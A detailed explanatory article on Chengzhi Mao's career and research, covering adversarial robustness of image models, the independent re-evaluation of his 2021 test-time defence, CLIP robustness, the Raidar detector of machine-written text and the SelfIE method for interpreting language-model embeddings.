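# Chengzhi Mao: career and research from Columbia to Mila and Rutgers

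## Posts, collaborators and the problems he works on

Chengzhi Mao is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey. He studies why machine-learning models fail outside the laboratory and how to make them more reliable. His doctoral research at Columbia University was mostly about image recognition, particularly models that give wrong answers when someone tampers slightly with a picture. Much of his work since then has been on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. He and his co-authors built Raidar, which detects machine-written text by having an LLM rewrite a passage and measuring how much of it changes. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) presents a way to make an LLM describe its own internal states in plain words.

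### Posts

Mao earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2018. He completed a doctorate in computer science in 2023 at Columbia, where Carl Vondrick and Junfeng Yang advised him. Columbia's online repository published his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Integrating Context*, on 4 October 2023.

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, posted a profile of Mao on 18 October 2023. He had a faculty job by then, or was about to start one. The profile lists him as a core academic member of Mila and as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University.

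Mao's position at Mila was a faculty post, but he was also a postdoc at Columbia around the same time. Rutgers University's *Reliable Machine Learning by Integrating Context* (2024), the notice for a talk he gave there on 21 March 2024, lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow at Columbia and as core faculty at Mila since 2023. *SelfIE*, from the same month, lists him under Columbia, Mila and McGill, with a Mila email address. He probably kept working with his old group at Columbia for some months after McGill appointed him. The exact dates of the McGill appointment are not public.

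The next two posts, at Google and Rutgers, are harder to date because Mao lists his jobs on his website without dates. He names Rutgers as his current employer and puts a job as research scientist at Google first among his earlier ones, ahead of Mila and McGill, which suggests that Google came after Montreal. Rutgers University's *Professors*, the department's staff list, has him as an assistant professor but gives no starting date.

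Mao's papers give some indication of where he works, since researchers list their employer under their names. *EditLord* (Li, Jan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automatic code editing in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists him at Rutgers. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which came out on 2 December 2025, also lists him there and gives a Rutgers email address for him. But *Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025), also from December, and *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), dated 18 December, list him at Google.

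An affiliation line often records where somebody did the work, and papers can come out long after the work is over, so he may not have held two jobs that month. Liu and colleagues mention that their first author did his part during an internship at Google, which fits this explanation. But overlapping university and company posts are also common in the field, so he could have held both. Mao was at Rutgers at some point in 2025 and had worked at Google by the end of that year. The dates he started at Rutgers and joined and left Google are not public.

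### Collaborators

Mao's website lists twelve selected papers from 2021 to 2025, and their coauthors give a fair picture of whom he works with and how that has changed.

Vondrick works on computer vision, the part of machine learning that deals with images and video. He co-wrote all eight listed papers from 2021 to 2024 and none of the four from 2025. Most of the eight cover vision problems, such as recognising objects or working out an object's three-dimensional shape from its shadow.

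Yang brings expertise in software systems and security. He is on six of the twelve papers, including two from 2025, so the collaboration has outlasted Mao's time at Columbia. *EditLord* draws on Yang's field for its tasks, which are speeding up slow programs, repairing security holes, and making decompiled code (an approximation of a program's source code, reconstructed from the finished program) more readable. Baishakhi Ray, another Columbia researcher, worked with Mao and Yang on that paper and on one from 2021.

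Hao Wang, an assistant professor at Rutgers, is now Mao's colleague there. His specialities include machine learning, statistical learning and deep learning, according to Rutgers University's *Hao Wang*. He and Mao first appear together on a 2021 paper about undoing adversarial attacks on images. They also wrote Raidar, with Vondrick and Yang, and a 2025 paper on attacking language models.

Mia Chiquier, a student at Columbia, was second author of the 2021 paper on undoing attacks and then led a project on disrupting automatic speech recognition. Haozhe Chen, also a Columbia student, was first author of *SelfIE*.

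In machine learning, a paper's first author usually did most of the hands-on work, and the last author is usually the senior researcher. Mao is first author on five of the eight papers from 2021 to 2024. He is first author on none of the four 2025 papers and last author on three. He moved from doing experiments to supervising them at about the time of *SelfIE*, on which a student is first author and he is last.

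### Recognition

Two of the papers on Mao's list are labeled "oral". Machine-learning conferences present most accepted papers as posters and select far fewer for talks, so an oral is a distinction. The first was "Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage", at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Chiquier was the first author, Mao the second and Vondrick the third, so she deserves at least as much credit as Mao. *Science* covered the work.

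The other oral presentation was *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2025) at NAACL, the conference of the Americas chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Yang and Mao are the paper's last two authors.

In its 2024 notice, Rutgers University credited Mao with a "CVPR doctoral award in 2023" (CVPR is a leading computer vision conference) but gave no further details. His own website lists no personal prizes.

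### The basic concepts

An **adversarial attack** is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. For a model *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* but is so small that a person would hardly notice it. A common rule limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

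A toy example helps show how such a tiny change could matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies every number in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A small colour image, 32 pixels by 32, consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the total for some photo of a cat be 0.9, so the label is correct.

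The attacker now lowers each number that has a positive weight and raises each number that has a negative one, always by the permitted 8/255 (about 0.031). Each shift lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. That takes the total below zero, so the classifier outputs "dog". Random noise of the same size would barely change the total, because the shifts would mostly cancel out.

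Real neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but attackers who have access to one can calculate which way to change each pixel to push the answer towards a mistake, and then take many small steps in that direction. The same idea applies to sound, as in Chiquier's project. A *jailbreak*, the usual counterpart for language models, is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, and it need not be small or hard to notice.

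**Robust accuracy** is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a stated limit. If a model labels 950 out of 1,000 photos correctly, and an attack then makes it get 450 of those wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

There is a catch in how researchers measure this. Strictly, a photo should count only if *no* permitted change can produce a mistake:

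robust accuracy = share of pairs (*x*, *y*) with *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ within the limit

For a large network, checking every δ is usually infeasible, so researchers run a particular attack and count the photos the model still classifies correctly. This count can be too high but never too low, because a better attack might fool the model on some of those photos. If a stronger attack fools the same model on another 200 photos, the 50% becomes 30%, though the model hasn't changed. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the attack used. The most demanding test is usually an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

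In the abstract of *Reliable Machine Learning via Integrating Context*, an RPI talk he gave as a final-year doctoral student, Mao promised vision systems that are robust "even in the worst case". One particular attack may fail to find the worst case, so withstanding it would not prove that claim.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a model might be trained on thousands of photos of cows, nearly all of them standing in green fields. It may do very well on new photos of cows in fields but badly on a cow at the beach, because during training a green background was almost as good a clue as the animal's shape.

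In his thesis, Mao argues more generally that neural networks often pick up correlations instead of the right signals, and so fail when the data shifts. His remedy is what he calls context, meaning structure in natural data, or knowledge from outside it, that indicates which signals a model should rely on. In the cow example, the outside knowledge is that the animal, not the scenery, determines the label.

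A model can perform well under distribution shift and badly under attack, or the reverse. Under distribution shift, the new photos simply differ from the training photos, and researchers measure how many the model gets right overall. An attacker instead searches for the most damaging change to each photo.

A **self-supervised objective** is a training goal computed from the data alone, without human labels. For example, a model can follow a small patch of a video forwards for some frames, then backwards to the first frame. It should end up where it started, and the distance by which it misses measures its error, so no one has to mark where anything is.

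Another widely used objective, the one behind the video generators that Zhang and colleagues studied, relies on noise. The computer takes a clean video and mixes in random noise:

noisy video = √α × clean video + √(1 − α) × noise

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. The model guesses the noise from the noisy video, and its error is the squared difference between the guess and the noise that was added. The computer made the noise, so it already has the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that generators trained this way represent motion well enough to tell apart two similar-looking deer that swap places, even though nobody had trained them to track objects.

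Self-supervised objectives have a second use that matters more for Mao's doctoral work. They need no labels, so one can compute them on a single new input while the model is in use, and a bad score may be a sign that something is wrong with that input.

A **large language model** is a neural network trained to predict text, which can answer questions and follow instructions. Its training is self-supervised because the text already contains the correct next word. Given "She put the kettle on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of one), and "stove" should get a high probability. To write a longer passage, the software picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further so that the likely continuation of a question is a helpful answer.

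An **embedding** is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of its input at a given layer. An LLM first turns each token into an embedding, then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Chen and colleagues describe each layer as two steps, with the result of each added to the token's existing list. The first step, attention, mixes in information from other tokens, and the second processes each token's list separately. The model converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer.

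The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", apart from any information about its position. A few layers later its representations differ, because attention has brought in information from "river" in one case and "savings" in the other.

An embedding from a model's middle layers can contain information the model has computed but not included in its output. This information is hard to read because the individual numbers in the embedding may mean nothing on their own. The standard tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from the embedding, such as whether a door in a text-based game is open. A probe needs labelled examples for each fact, and it can find only what researchers thought to look for.

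## Doctoral work at Columbia: making image recognition robust, 2018 to 2023

### The thesis

Mao's thesis brings together the main papers of his doctorate and proposes using context to address networks' tendency to learn correlations instead of the right signals. He distinguishes the intrinsic structure of natural data from knowledge that comes from outside the data. For example, two crops of the same photo of a dog share intrinsic structure, so a network should represent them similarly.

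The thesis has three parts. In the first, Mao uses intrinsic structure, mainly by adjusting each image when the network classifies it. In the second, he uses outside knowledge about causes and about how visual tasks relate to each other. The third is about securing, interpreting and controlling *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many applications.

He bases his claim of worst-case robustness on the first part, and he calls it an analytical result with strong empirical gains. The best test of that claim came later, when another group tried hard to break the method from a 2021 paper on undoing adversarial attacks.

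### Reversing an attack

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) proposed a test-time defence in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, which they presented at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. A test-time defence does extra computation on each input when the model is used, instead of changing how the model is trained.

Start with the attack. The attacker looks for an altered image *x*ₐ, close to the original *x*, that makes the network as wrong as possible:

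maximise *L*c(*x*ₐ, *y*), with no number in *x*ₐ more than ε away from its value in *x*

The classification loss *L*c measures how badly the network's answer fits the correct label *y*. The defender would like to reverse the attack by finding a second small change that lowers *L*c again, but computing *L*c requires *y*, which the network is supposed to work out.

Mao and his co-authors got round this by swapping in a self-supervised objective *L*s, which needs only the image. The defender looks for a repair *r*:

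minimise *L*s(*x*ₐ + *r*), with no number in *r* larger than εᵥ

For *L*s they used a *contrastive loss*. The software makes several views of the incoming image by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. A small network, which they had trained beforehand on clean images, turns each view into a list of numbers *z*. Views of the same image should get similar lists, and views of different images should get dissimilar ones. For two views *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

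−log [ exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ]

where cos is a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, the sum runs over the matching view and the views of other images, and τ is a constant, set to 0.2 in training.

For a made-up example, suppose two views of an attacked photo have a similarity of 0.6, and three views of other photos each have a similarity of 0.2 to the first view. The loss is then about 0.34, and computing it doesn't require knowing what the photo shows. If a repair raises the similarity of the matching pair to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.09.

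This helps only if attacks disturb the contrastive loss. Mao and colleagues found that they do, even though the attacker never targets it. One likely reason is that the contrastive network takes the classifier's internal features as input, so a change that distorts those features affects both the classifier's output and the contrastive loss.

The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the incoming image.
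2. Make the views and compute the contrastive loss.
3. Calculate which way to change each pixel to lower the loss, and take a small step in that direction.
4. If any number has moved more than εᵥ from its value in the incoming image, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 rounds, then classify the result.

They set εᵥ to twice the attacker's limit. If an attack can change each number by up to 8/255, the repair can change it by up to 16/255, which is more than enough to get back to the original image. The defender can't tell attacked images from clean ones, so the repair is applied to every image, which often lowers accuracy on clean images slightly.

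What if the attacker knows about the repair? The authors considered attacking the whole pipeline directly, but thought that the calculation would be too unstable to work well. They instead had the attacker look for images that fool the classifier and already have a low contrastive loss, which would leave the defence little to fix:

maximise *L*c(*x*ₐ, *y*) − λ*L*s(*x*ₐ)

A larger λ means more effort goes into looking natural. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, with a model called Semi-SL. Its makers had already hardened it with *adversarial training* (training on attacked images) and extra unlabelled photos.

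At λ = 0, an ordinary attack, robust accuracy was 62.30% without the repair and 64.64% with it. At λ = 4 the repair no longer helped, but the attack was so weak that robust accuracy was about 70.6% with or without it. Mao and colleagues called this a "lose-lose situation for the attacker", because the defence repairs some of the damage if the attacker ignores it, and trying to evade it makes the attack less damaging. They concluded that the attacker's best choice was λ = 0, and used ordinary attacks in their remaining experiments.

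They also offered a proof, probably the analytical result that the thesis mentions, about the highest accuracy a classifier could reach with the information it has. That maximum rises if restoring natural structure recovers information about the label that the attack had corrupted. The proof doesn't guarantee a gain in robust accuracy, because a given network's accuracy need not rise with the maximum.

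For Semi-SL, the repair raised robust accuracy from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, and from 60.90% to 63.83% under the C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Mao and his coauthors reported first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

Oddly, AutoAttack did slightly more damage than C&W to the undefended model but seemed about four points weaker against the repaired one.

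### The re-evaluation

In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested nine defences of this kind in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. For Mao's, they used the published code and the Semi-SL model, and designed an adaptive attack against the classifier and the repair together. Robust accuracy was 58.4% with the repair, against 59.4% for the same model without it. The defence also made classifying an image take about 407 times as long.

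A one-point drop is too small to make much of. The important finding is that the gain had disappeared.

To improve an attack on the full defence, Croce and colleagues needed to know how each pixel affects the final answer, but tracing that effect back through 40 rounds of repair can give useless numbers. They used a known shortcut called BPDA, which runs the real repair and then calculates each pixel's effect as though the repair had left the image unchanged. Because the repair uses different random noise and crops each time, they averaged the calculation over 16 runs.

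They also explained the AutoAttack figure. Mao's group had run AutoAttack on the undefended model and then passed the resulting images to the defended one. But AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. Semi-SL withstood the attack on about 602 of every 1,000 photos, so at least that many of the "attacked" photos were clean. A failed attack can still leave an image close to the point where the classifier changes its answer, and the repair may then push it past that point. Because AutoAttack returned clean images instead, the test hardly ever included such cases.

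The replication gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Croce's team got 67.0% with AutoAttack used in the same way. Switching to a version of a related attack, APGD, that always returns the most damaging image it has found lowered the figure to 63.9%. Aiming the attack at the full defence lowered it by another five and a half points.

| Test on CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 | Without repair | With repair |
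|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, aimed at the undefended model (Mao and colleagues) | 60.22% | 67.79% |
| C&W, aimed at the undefended model (Mao and colleagues) | 60.90% | 63.83% |
| APGD, aimed at the undefended model (Croce and colleagues) | 59.4% | 63.9% |
| APGD, aimed at the model in use (Croce and colleagues) | 59.4% | 58.4% |

So the software default explains only part of the overestimate. The larger part came from the belief that an informed attacker could do no better than an uninformed one. An attacker only needs the classifier to be wrong after the defence has changed the image within its limit. The lose-lose argument assumes that the attacker must also give the image a low contrastive loss, leaving the defence nothing to repair. Croce and colleagues made much the same objection to another defence in their study. They advised that an adaptive attack should be stronger than an ordinary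 one, and named Mao's paper as one where it wasn't.

Another test raises doubts about the source of the original gain. The contrastive loss compares each image with others, which the released code took from the same batch of attacked images. Croce's team wrote their own version, which used a separate set of images hidden from the attacker. This should, if anything, have helped the defence, but they found no improvement over the undefended model, even against attacks that didn't account for the repair.

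The evaluators found that all nine defences, including the one from Mao's group, were less robust than reported. None of the five built on an already robust model made that model more robust. The evaluators still thought the general approach was promising.

### Mao's reply

Mao's group responded in a footnote to *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), objecting that Croce's team had used batches of only 50 images. A smaller batch weakens the defence because it gives the contrastive loss fewer images to compare against. Croce's team had reduced the batch size from 512 so that the test would run on a single graphics processor, and had acknowledged that this might hurt the defence.

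Mao and colleagues ran their own test in batches of 400 on a sample from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Under a BPDA attack, robust accuracy was 26.5% for the undefended model and 28.8% with the contrastive repair, so the repair seemed to help in this test.

This answers the criticism only in part. The disputed result was on CIFAR-10, and the 2023 paper has no CIFAR-10 test. Adding random noise to the ImageNet photos gave 28.0%, so the contrastive loss can account for less than a point. Batch size also seems unlikely to have been the main problem, because Croce had closely reproduced the original results with small batches for attacks aimed at the undefended model (63.9% against a reported 63.83%). The obvious way to find out would be to repeat the full adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512.

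The same paper also tests *segmentation*, in which a model labels every pixel of a scene, and scores it by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. On two datasets, using models without adversarial training, the older contrastive repair scored lower under BPDA than no defence at all: 5.45 against 6.46 on PASCAL VOC, and 2.35 against 2.62 on MS-COCO. The paper suggests that this is because contrastive learning works best when a picture has one central object, and these scenes have many.

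Their replacement was *equivariance*, which means that if you flip a photo, run the model and flip the output back, you should get the same answer as for the original photo. Attacks often break this match, so the new defence looks for a small change to the image that restores it. It checks eight transformations, including flips, rotations and changes of size, and compares the results at every position in the image, which provides far more information than one score for the whole picture.

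Under BPDA, the method reached 30.4% on ImageNet and 25.68 on PASCAL VOC. These are the group's own figures, but they come from a tougher kind of test than in 2021. The method is also slow, taking about 1.65 seconds per image on MS-COCO instead of 0.016, and it lowered the score on clean PASCAL VOC images from 69.52 to 56.58.

### Causes, visual words and captions

Mao's other doctoral papers include work on distribution shift. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, which appeared at CVPR in 2021, tackled misleading clues, such as the hand that often appears in photos of ladles. They used an image generator to make extra training pictures, and varied things like viewpoint and background in the same way for every category, so that these no longer gave the label away. Merely sampling more pictures from the generator would have copied the biases of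 its training data. A standard network trained with their method got 39.3% right on ObjectNet, a test set of objects in unusual settings, over nine points above the published benchmark. (The author list for this paper on Mao's website is wrong: it includes Baishakhi Ray and leaves out Hao Wang, who was therefore already working with Mao in 2020.)

During an internship at Google, Mao worked on the *vision transformer*, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that these networks relied too much on texture and too little on shape. To fix this, they matched each patch to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of 1,024 "visual words". A slight change to a patch usually leaves its entry the same, and since one entry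 carries little detail, the network has to rely more on how the patches fit together. Stylized-ImageNet tests this most directly, because it repaints photos in the style of paintings so that texture becomes misleading. Accuracy on that test rose from 10.39% to a still low 22.19% when the network received only the codebook entries, while accuracy on ordinary photos barely changed. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2022.

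In the last of these projects, Mao returned to attacks, this time on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can sort photos into categories without being trained on those categories, by checking which category name fits best. Ordinary adversarial training damages this ability, called *zero-shot* classification. Mao and four co-authors developed TeCoA, first released in December 2022, which trains the model to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to that of its correct text and far from the wrong ones. They reported an average gain of 31 points in robustness over plain CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of the field, credits them as the first to see that ordinary adversarial training broke the link between images and text.

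However, the original tests were mild. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) points out that training used attacks of only two steps and a limit of 1/255. That is an eighth of the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The method has held up better than the model Mao's group released. *Robust CLIP* (2024) retrained TeCoA with different settings at the same limit and got significantly better results.

Adversarial training is still a widely adopted defence, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Much of the newer work on models like CLIP tries to add robustness without losing what the model learned about matching images to text. TeCoA remains a standard baseline, for example in *AGFT* (2026).

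## Machine-written text and the inside of language models, 2023 to 2024

Mao moved from images to language with Raidar and SelfIE. Raidar uses an LLM's existing ability to rewrite text, and SelfIE uses its ability to summarise, so neither needs further training of the LLM itself.

### How Raidar works

In *Raidar* (2024), presented at ICLR, Mao, Vondrick and colleagues found that an LLM asked to rewrite a passage tends to change more of it if a person wrote it than if a machine did. They think this is because LLMs write in likely patterns, so their text leaves another LLM little to improve. People don't necessarily prefer machine-written text. In one study, three participants preferred the machine-written version for 53% of restaurant and shop reviews but only 27% of scientific abstracts.

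The basic measure is

*L* = *D*(*F*(*p*, *x*), *x*)

where *x* is the passage, *p* is an instruction such as "Help me polish this", *F*(*p*, *x*) is the LLM's rewrite, and *D* measures how far the rewrite is from the original. For *D*, the authors mainly use edit distance, counted in single characters. Turning "good soup" into "great soup" takes four edits, for example. Long passages offer more to change, so they convert the count into a similarity score:

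similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

"Great soup" has ten characters, including the space, so the score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A higher score means less has changed.

In a hypothetical example, a customer and a chatbot each write a 200-character review. The customer's has slang and a run-on sentence, and the LLM's slightly shorter rewrite is 90 edits away, giving a score of 1 − 90/200 = 0.55. The LLM replaces only a few words in the chatbot's review, for 24 edits and a score of 0.88. If most human reviews score below 0.7 and most machine reviews score above it, 0.7 is a reasonable threshold.

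Mao and his co-authors call this first signal *invariance*. The second, *equivariance*, is the language version of flipping a photo and flipping the output back, which Mao had used against attacks on images:

*L* = *D*(*F*(*T*⁻¹, *F*(*p*, *F*(*T*, *x*))), *F*(*p*, *x*))

Here *T* might be an instruction for the LLM to give the passage the opposite meaning, and *T*⁻¹ an instruction to reverse the meaning again. The result after both steps should resemble a direct rewrite, and the resemblance tends to be closer for machine-written text.

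The third signal is *uncertainty*. The LLM rewrites the same passage several times, and the software adds up the edit distances between the results:

*U* = Σ *D*(*x*′ᵢ, *x*′ⱼ), over pairs of rewrites *i* and *j*

Rewrites of machine text usually differ less from each other. The original passage plays no part in this calculation.

To make a detector, the authors repeat the measurement with several instructions, each time recording the similarity score and a second number based on how many short groups of words the two texts share. They then train a small standard classifier on these numbers, not the words themselves, using passages of known origin. The detector needs only the LLM's written output, whereas the strongest earlier detectors needed the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which companies often keep private.

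### The reported gains

The authors tested Raidar on news, creative writing, student essays, Python code, Yelp reviews and abstracts of machine-learning papers, with GPT-3.5-Turbo doing the rewriting. They compared it with four alternatives:

- asking GPT directly whether a machine wrote the passage
- GPTZero, a commercial service
- DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a passage and checks how its probability under a language model responds
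- Ghostbuster, a classifier trained on word probabilities from language models

They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged passages that a machine really wrote) with recall (the share of machine-written passages that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gain of "up to 29 points" reported in the abstract comes from the code column of the main results, where Raidar scored 95.38 and Ghostbuster 65.97. DetectGPT did slightly better than Ghostbuster on code, so Raidar led the best alternative by 28 points. Its lead in creative writing was only one point.

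A useless detector can also get a fairly high F1 score. If half the passages are machine-written, a detector that flags every passage has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. The last column of the table gives the F1 of such a detector for each domain, assuming that the test passages had the same mix of human and machine text as the full datasets.

| Domain | Best alternative | Raidar, invariance | Raidar, equivariance | Raidar, uncertainty | Flagging everything |
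|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 54.74 | 60.29 | 58.00 | 60.27 | 56.8 |
| Creative writing | 61.81 | 62.88 | 60.27 | 60.27 | 59.9 |
| Student essays | 52.29 | 64.81 | 60.07 | 57.69 | 55.1 |
| Code | 67.39 | 95.38 | 80.55 | 77.14 | 66.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 71.47 | 87.75 | 83.50 | 81.79 | 66.7 |
| Abstracts | 76.82 | 81.94 | 75.74 | 83.33 | 66.7 |

Raidar did very well on code and reviews, though the code dataset was the smallest, with 164 programs of each kind. On news and creative writing it was only three or four points better than flagging everything. The simplest signal, invariance, was the best of the three on every dataset except abstracts.

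The authors also trained the classifier on one kind of writing and tested it on another. In these tests, Raidar's best scores were 56.87 on news, 59.47 on creative writing and 52.77 on essays. Ghostbuster did worse on all three, and much worse on news (34.01), but a detector that flagged every text as machine-written would have roughly matched or beaten Raidar.

Results also varied when the test passages came from an LLM missing from the training data. F1 ranged from 48.74 on abstracts to 91.43 on code, both written by GPT-3.5. People who try to evade detectors, including this kind, can often succeed.

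### Training the rewriter

Results across domains were weak partly because how much an LLM changes a text depends on the kind of text as well as on who wrote it. A cutoff that works for reviews may fail for legal documents. In *Learning to Rewrite*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), with Yang and Mao as the last two authors, tried to fix this by training the rewriting model itself. They wanted it to change human text a lot and leave machine text alone, so that a single cutoff would work everywhere.

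Edit distance is hard to train on because it changes in whole steps, while training relies on quantities that change smoothly. The researchers instead used the model's loss on the passage, which is high when the model assigns the wording a low probability. Training lowers this loss for machine text and raises it for human text.

The second push could continue indefinitely and ruin the model, so they set a threshold and skipped any passage already on the correct side of it, which concentrates the training on the hard cases.

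They tested the method on 21 kinds of text, with machine versions from four LLMs, and reported the AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written passage as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. The new method averaged 0.9009, and about 0.045 of that came from skipping the easy passages. Raidar, using the same Llama 3 model without the extra training, averaged 0.7970.

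Raidar scored 0.3840 on code in this comparison, which is worse than guessing. Code had been its best domain in the original paper, which used a different rewriter and different programs.

On M4, a separate dataset with other domains and other LLMs, the fully trained version fell to 0.6561, below plain Raidar's 0.6931. A version with about a quarter as many trainable parameters reached 0.7398. Training the rewriter can therefore help on unfamiliar text, but training too many parameters makes it overfit to its training data. The method is also slow, taking 13.5 seconds for a 120-word passage.

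### Tests by other groups

The most useful outside test of Raidar is in *Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper promotes a rival detector, but it gives every rewriting method the same rewrites, generated by Google's Gemma 2, which makes the comparison fairer. On GPT-3.5 text from the same 21 domains, Raidar averaged 0.745, third out of twelve methods and well behind the rival's 0.948. On code it scored 0.539, so it again did not reproduce its original success there.

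Raidar did better on news, encyclopedia-style text and stories from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with averages between 0.825 and 0.932. All three models came out after the ones in the original paper, so the signal wasn't limited to early chatbots. But they are now old, and these results may not hold for current models.

Zhou and colleagues also offer an explanation of why rewriting works. They treat every possible text as a point in space, and the texts a given LLM would produce as a flat surface within it. They assume that rewriting moves a text close to the nearest point on the surface. Machine text is already there and hardly moves, while human text may move further. Under these assumptions, they prove that the average distance moved is at least as large for human text as for machine text, and that the averages are equal only if human text also lies on the surface. If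 this picture is roughly right, this difference should shrink as LLMs get better at writing like people.

Later tests suggest that the choice of rewriting model matters a great deal, although Mao's group had reported that the effect appears whichever model is used. In *Counter Turing Test (CT²)*, Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024) ran Raidar on Hindi news with a small Gemma model as the rewriter. F1 was between 95 and 98 on articles by Gemma models but only 61 to 71 on articles by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

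A test on a real influence campaign supports the same conclusion. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to a pro-Russian operation. LLMs had almost certainly written the articles, because 50 of the sites had accidentally published fragments of the operators' instructions or other traces of LLM use. Insikt Group, which investigates such campaigns, had attributed the articles to models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

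If Insikt Group was right, Llama models should change the propaganda less than they change ordinary French journalism. All three Llama-based models that Icard and colleagues tried did so. But so did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, and a Mistral model showed the largest gap. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the propaganda more than the journalism.

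The authors take this as support for the Llama attribution and a hint that Mistral models were also involved. The evidence for both is fairly weak because the two sets of articles differ in much more than who wrote them. For example, the propaganda was vaguer and quoted fewer people, which could also affect how much a model rewrites. The study also compared averages and didn't measure how often Raidar would classify a single article correctly. Each rewriting model took about 95 hours to run on a graphics processor.

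Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, reported 53% accuracy for a baseline inspired by Raidar on *New York Times* articles and machine-written counterparts. They replaced Raidar's trained classifier with a fixed cut-off on edit distance. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) gives 0.5300 for the same baseline and 0.8457 with a different cut-off, but calls these F1 scores. About 86% of the test articles were machine-written, so labelling every article as machine-written would beat both figures on either measure. The low result was mainly due to the cut-off, and the test provides little evidence of how well Raidar works with its classifier.

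Researchers still use Raidar as a point of comparison. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) included a version of it among the 36 text detectors in *DetectZoo*, a toolkit for comparing them.

### How SelfIE works

SelfIE appeared at ICML in 2024, after Mao had joined McGill and Mila. Chen and colleagues wanted to describe an embedding in ordinary language without deciding beforehand what to look for. A linear probe, by contrast, checks an embedding for one chosen fact.

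Asking the model for its reasons is unreliable. In one of their examples, LLaMA answered "Yes" to a moral dilemma when limited to one word, but changed its answer when also asked to explain, so the explanation couldn't account for the original "Yes".

SelfIE works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt of interest and save one embedding, such as the one for the word "syrup" at some middle layer.
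2. Write a second prompt that asks for a summary of a message, with a placeholder where the message should be.
3. Run the same model on the second prompt, but at an early layer, usually the third, overwrite the placeholder's embedding with the saved one.
4. Let the model write its summary, which serves as a description of the saved embedding.
5. Score each word of the description by how much the insertion raised its probability.

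For a physics question about syrup, the descriptions moved from "glittery" in the early layers to thickness and then to viscosity, the concept needed to answer it.

The researchers hypothesize that an embedding from a late layer can still make sense at the third layer because each layer adds its results to the existing list of numbers, so all layers share roughly the same format. In their tests, insertion generally worked better before layer 20 than after it. Later insertion may leave too few layers for the information to reach the output.

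The score in step 5 is needed because LLMs keep writing once they have started:

score = P(word, with the embedding inserted) − P(word, without it)

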